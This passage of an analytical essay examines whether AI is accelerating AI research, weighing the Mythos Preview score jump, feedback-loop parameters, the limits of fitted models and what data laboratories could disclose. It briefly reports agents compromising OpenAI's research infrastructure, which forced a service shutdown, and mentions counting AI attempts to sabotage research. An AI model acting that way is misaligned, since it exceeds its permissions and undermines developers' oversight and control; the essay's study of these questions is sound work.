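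A single large jump can look like a faster trend. If progress continues at 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 10, that year's gain is 25 points. A straight line through the start and end of that year is 1.7 times as steep as before, but the following year's gain would be 15 points again.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with tasks of any length, and AI speeding up research. The first two seemed most plausible at the time. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was a much larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that a temporary excess of training compute caused the jump, in which case later models would improve more slowly.

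Ramez Naam argued that there was no jump. Naam converted Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's scale. The result, about 161, was on the existing trend for all developers. Todd was told that even this score was probably slightly too high. Anthropic had anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI had, which raised Anthropic's scores.

A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out in reply that the conversion uses the same scores as Anthropic's chart and compares them with those of OpenAI and Google models. It is therefore not an independent measurement of Mythos Preview, but it does show that a model can be far ahead of Anthropic's trend without being ahead of the industry's. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding by agents. He would pay more attention to the index for that reason, because coding matters more to the feedback loop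 than advanced mathematics does. But Anthropic may also optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally.

Later models provide a better test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. The internal models in METR's chart don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. After redrawing the chart with different selections of models, dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well, and would make the lasting acceleration smaller than METR's central estimate.

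The cause is harder to establish, but nostalgebraist argues from the timing that it was reasoning training. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling. This explanation would also fit METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup across all developers, because models from companies that had already sped up would raise the earlier pace against which the speedup is measured.

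METR partly allows for this, since it attributes the start of the acceleration to a mixture of causes and only the current pace mainly to AI. But a lasting increase in pace is not by itself evidence that AI caused it, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, at a time when agents were of little help. Records of which improvements raised Anthropic's scores, and whether people or AI found them, might distinguish the two explanations.

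### A faster rate and a self-sustaining one

Even if AI did double the pace of progress at Anthropic, that progress may not sustain its own acceleration. A one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If λ and β are both one and effort doubles every year, algorithmic efficiency, A, also doubles every year. The table shows what happens if AI suddenly quadruples research effort and then provides no further boost.

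| Year | A without AI | A with constant fourfold uplift | Growth over the year with uplift | Uplift needed for A to quadruple every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5.0-fold | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 2.6-fold | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 29 | 2.2-fold | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 61 | 2.1-fold | 24 |

In the first year, A grows more than twice as fast, measured in log points, as it would without AI. By the fourth year, its growth is almost back to the old rate, although researchers still get four times as much done. For A to keep growing at twice the old rate, quadrupling every year, the uplift has to double every year. This is why Cotra expects that the uplift Anthropic needs will keep rising.

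Feedback can also make progress permanently faster without making it self-sustaining. If r × u × v is 0.5, each 1% gain in A eventually leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress then settles at twice the rate it would have without feedback, as long as growing staff and compute keep supplying the initial gains. If they stopped growing, progress would slow down.

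In general, feedback multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − ruv). The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts ruv at roughly 0.56, which would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. A factor of 2.4 requires a ruv of only 0.58. Larger training runs also improve the AI systems that do research, so an even smaller ruv could produce the same speedup.

About a year of faster progress at Anthropic could therefore reflect a temporary boost, a permanently higher rate or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Over the next few years, the pace would fall back in the first case, hold steady in the second and keep rising in the third. But a rising pace would not be enough evidence of self-sustaining acceleration if staff or compute had also begun to grow faster.

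METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica. Davidson regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with fixed compute. Progress sped up even though compute did not grow faster. If AI labour was the cause, this is hard to reconcile with the view that labour and compute can barely replace each other.

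If AI did not cause the speed-up, Davidson argues, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which raises the estimated return to research. Doubts about AI's contribution thus weaken the evidence for one link in the loop, from AI to faster research, but strengthen it for another, from research to better AI. But this argument holds only if the unexpected gains continue. If they came from reasoning training, which a laboratory can introduce only once, they are weak evidence of the return to later research.

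## Why the parts do not yet make a fitted model, and what data would allow one

Researchers could compare these explanations by estimating all the links of the loop together. They would look for one set of parameters that reproduces the yearly record of staff, compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability, then test it on later years. A computer could do the fitting in seconds, but very different sets of parameters fit the existing record equally well and imply very different futures.

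### Inputs that grew together

Suppose that research effort is the product of labour and experiment compute, each raised to a power, and that the two exponents sum to one. If both inputs have tripled every year, effort has also tripled every year whatever the exponents are, so past data cannot be used to estimate them.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Growth in effort when both inputs triple | Growth in effort with ten times the labour and no extra compute |
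|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3-fold | 1.6-fold |

Automated research would resemble the last column because its labour would grow rapidly. Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster staff must work to double overall progress (about 40 times or about five), perhaps partly because nobody has reliably estimated this exponent.

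Staff and compute have grown at different rates, but if both rates are steady, researchers still can't separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI are 0.85 log points a year for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. With an exponent of 0.8 on labour, research effort grew by 0.94 log points a year and the return to research, r, is 1.17. With an exponent of 0.2, effort grew by 1.21 and r is 0.91. Both pairs of values fit the growth in efficiency exactly. To choose between them, researchers would need data from periods in which the ratio of staff to compute changed at different speeds.

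AI's own contribution to research is just as hard to isolate, because capability has also risen steadily. Suppose that staff and compute add 1.10 log points a year to research effort, capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If better models add nothing to research, r is 1. If each ECI point adds 0.05 log points to research effort, effort grows by 1.80 log points a year and r is 0.61. The same data fit both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether there is any feedback from better models to research.

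In OpenAI's data, for example, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Either Codex or the added compute could explain the extra experiments.

### The growth-ratio shortcut when growth changes

Most estimates of r avoid the need for separate exponents by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. This works only while both rates are steady. The next table assumes a true r of one throughout and shows what happens to the estimate if research effort has been doubling every year and suddenly starts to quadruple every year.

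| Time since the change | Measured r if λ and β are 1 | Measured r if λ and β are 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just after | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 years | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 4 years | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Anyone using the shortcut would conclude that the return to research had halved, when in fact algorithmic progress had not yet caught up with the extra effort.

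The change also creates an opportunity, because the speed of the recovery depends on β, which steady growth cannot reveal. Cunningham and colleagues derive the relationship that researchers would need:

rate of change of ln(growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

To use it, researchers have to measure how fast the growth rate itself is changing. In the example, after one year efficiency is growing about 3.0-fold a year if β is 1 and about 2.3-fold a year if β is 0.25. Published estimates of past efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so current methods could not detect such a difference.

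The shortcut does not work when feedback is strong. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so the two growth rates are always equal. The shortcut therefore gives an r of one, although the true value is 0.63 when progress fades and 1.71 when it accelerates. Tadepalli defends the shortcut only for a historical period when the number of researchers grew and AI did little of the research. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring r outside steady growth as one of the next steps for research.

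### A process that keeps changing

A longer record would help only if it described the same process throughout. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so r is 1, and an invention such as reasoning training then adds a one-time tenfold gain. Over a three-year period that includes the invention, efficiency rises 270-fold instead of 27-fold, and the measured r is 1.7. Whether 1.7 or 1 is the better guide to the next three years depends on how often research produces inventions of that size, and a record with only one of them is not enough to estimate that frequency.

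Coding agents have changed the link from capability to research. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using them more for every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs, though they still used them very little for high-level planning. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. A value of u measured in January would therefore mostly reflect help with coding and might be wrong by August.

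Discarding the older data would leave very little. Only six complete quarters passed between the release of Claude Code in February 2025 and the end of September 2026. Even a simple version of the loop has six free parameters: λ, β, v, the weight on labour, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and the exponent γ on capability in the formula for AI labour. A model with that many could probably match six quarterly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency even if its equations were wrong.

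The equations may also fail outside the range of past data. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With λ at 0.5, a million times the research effort would immediately make progress 1,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take less than nine hours. Many experiments take longer than that, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is, so a sudden large increase in effort speeds up progress much less. Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate. Data from years in which inputs roughly tripled are unlikely to show which version is right.

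### Short records that companies control

OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments only since January 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that figures for training compute have become harder to find since 2024, when many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training.

The companies also decide what outsiders see. In June 2026, Anthropic published internal data it had never reported, but in the autumn it redacted most of the material METR had found most informative. When OpenAI released its September figures, a member of the OpenAI team warned that, by default, only people inside a few frontier laboratories would see recursive self-improvement happening, and asked other companies to publish too.

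Voluntary disclosure can bias a fitted model even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks ten indicators of research speed, of which five rise by 50% and five stay the same. The average gain is 25%, but if the company publishes only the rising indicators, it will look like 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest that some companies could instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. If companies' motives for disclosure change over time, a fitted model could show a change in the pace of research when only what they publish has changed.

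### Matching data to parameters

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could measure and share. The three largest gaps they identify are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, the division of R&D spending among inputs, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also want efficiency estimates at several scales of training, which would help separate v from the effect of more training compute. Current estimates use that effect in place of v.

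Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible and commercially sensitive each one is. Seven of the metrics would help to estimate a growth model. Many of the others, such as the number of times AI systems try to sabotage research, concern human oversight and do not enter such a model.

| Data | What it would help to estimate | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, by year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
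| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth of human research labour | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute by use, including internal inference | Growth and weights of experiment and inference compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | Weight on labour | High | Moderate |
| Staff surveys on productivity | u, roughly | High | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | u | Moderate | Low to moderate |
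| Researchers' time by activity | Which human tasks limit u | Moderate | Low to moderate |

Even a few percentages from a company's accounts would replace some of the present guesswork. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its R&D budget on researchers, 46% on experiment compute, 14% on inference compute and 10% on final training. Final training isn't part of research effort, so the weights are shares of the other 90%: 0.33 for researchers, 0.51 for experiment compute and 0.16 for inference compute. If γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, u is between about 0.02 and 0.05.

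Such figures would still be hard to interpret. Compute's share of spending can rise because AI has taken over human work, but also because training runs got larger, chip prices changed or the company wasted compute. Chan and colleagues expect that headcount could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each remaining researcher more valuable.

Researchers disagree about which gap matters most. Tadepalli would start with the growth of efficiency, the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's calibration. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. They differ largely because they use different models. Tadepalli infers AI's contribution from the lengths of tasks AI can complete, so the calibration does not need a direct estimate of u.

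### Experiments on labour and compute

Better records would not fully separate the effects of inputs that grew together, because laboratories choose their inputs for reasons connected with their progress. If a team gets more chips because it has a promising idea, the chips may seem to have caused success that came from the idea.

The same thing can happen with AI agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a 2026 benchmark of coding agents, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs when the agent and model were held fixed. But an agent may continue for longer because its search is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that forcing an agent to use more compute would raise its score.

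Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute. The range of budgets matters as much as the randomisation. The table assumes that labour and compute start with equal weights and that λ is one.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with twice the labour | With twice the labour and compute | With ten times the labour |
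|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2 | 4.33 |

Doubling a team's staff would produce a gain of 33% if there is a severe bottleneck and 46% if substitution is easy. Research results vary so much between teams that an experiment would need a very large number of teams to distinguish the two. The difference would be obvious with ten times the staff, but few laboratories would give randomly chosen teams that many people.

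AI agents are a cheaper stand-in for human researchers. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, charges each agent's use of its services to a fixed budget and stops all paid work, including training runs in progress, when the money runs out. Researchers can repeat an experiment with a larger budget and change nothing else. But the agent decides how to divide the budget between generating data, training and evaluation, so this measures the return to resources as a whole. To separate labour from compute, researchers would need to set a budget for each. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to this in their test of research judgement, which gave each run 40 hours of chip time and a separate limit of 120 hours of elapsed time.

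Agents may also run out of useful things to do for reasons that don't apply to people. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark based on real AI research, agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. The agents then spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments, apparently because they lost track of their work as their records grew longer. Doubling such an agent's time from nine hours to 18 would therefore seem to show that labour adds little without more chips. Newer agents may keep improving their results for longer, but an experiment would have to check this. For forecasts of automated research, however, the return to agents' labour may be more relevant than the return to human labour.

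Accidents can sometimes substitute for experiments. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, presumably with little change in staff. Weekly data on research results from that summer might show how much the lost compute mattered. The evidence would be weak, though, because researchers were also rebuilding their workflows. In addition, the pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release lasted only two weeks.

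The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for both gives λ, and the other two answers give the weights. Together, the three answers also indicate whether the inputs can replace each other. Suppose managers expect 1.5 times as much progress with twice the researchers and 1.2 times as much with twice the compute. If the two effects multiplied, doubling both would give 1.8 times as much. An answer of 1.9 would mean that each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, while 1.7 would mean that they partly replace each other. The conclusion thus depends on differences of a few percent, and people's guesses about a situation they have never seen are probably not that precise.

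Such surveys might still improve with better questions. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outside researchers write the questionnaire, since laboratories may not know what to ask. Another contributor objected to asking how much AI speeds up current work, because a company with AI does different work from one without it.

### Confidentiality and legal requirements

The most useful figures are often the most sensitive. Competitors could learn from a breakdown of compute how large a laboratory's resources are and how well it uses them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

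Industry totals protect companies, but they can remove information a model needs. Suppose two laboratories start at the same size. One doubles its staff and quadruples its compute, while the other quadruples its staff and doubles its compute. Comparing their progress would give some evidence about which input matters more. In the combined figures, staff and compute both triple, so any pair of exponents that sum to one fits again.

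An outside evaluator could instead fit the model to each company's confidential data and publish only the parameters. Chan and colleagues suggest a related arrangement in which companies hire outside organisations to collect data by a standard method. A standard method would also make companies easier to compare, since they currently define tasks and AI contributions differently. Readers would still have to trust the analysis, because they could not repeat it without the confidential data.

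The laws that Chan and colleagues describe require little of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but a developer could apparently do so without saying how it divides its research budget. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute for the systems it covers, which could help estimate algorithmic efficiency but not the weights on research inputs.

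Companies' safety commitments mostly set thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, for example, is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Judging whether a model has crossed such a threshold doesn't produce yearly data that others could use to fit an economic model. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and promised to continue doing so "even without such a requirement".

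### The case for tracking a few indicators

Some researchers doubt that a full model is worth the effort. In a comment on Ho and Whitfill's essay, one reader proposed studying the tasks that AI would have to automate and the weaknesses that prevent it from doing so, such as difficulty learning from few examples or continuing to learn after training. Progress on those weaknesses might be better evidence of a coming acceleration than an estimate of λ.

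Indicators also depend less on any one theory. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together, because each has different faults. If AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while their work contained more errors, a company would have reason to worry whatever the return to research. That warning could come years before anyone had enough data to fit a model.

Simpler models are a possible compromise. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's simulation, which METR published in February 2026, predicted 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption drives the result, but data that show only steady growth still can't determine the values of all eight. Cunningham and colleagues simplify further by measuring the strength of each link without modelling the tasks behind it. Tadepalli argues that a task-based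 model makes better use of historical data, though it needs more assumptions.

However, an indicator is hard to interpret without some model. For example, if research needs every task in fixed proportions, automating 45% of tasks instead of 40% raises a given staff's maximum output by 9%, while automating 95% instead of 90% doubles it. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck might barely change their metrics even as progress sped up enormously. They also note that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

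The better approach depends on the decision. A company that has promised to act when its progress doubles needs a reliable measure of progress, but does not need to estimate the exponents. A government that wants to know whether limiting the supply of chips would stop an acceleration needs to know how well AI labour can replace experiment compute. That cannot be determined from indicators collected in years when compute was growing, however carefully companies report them.
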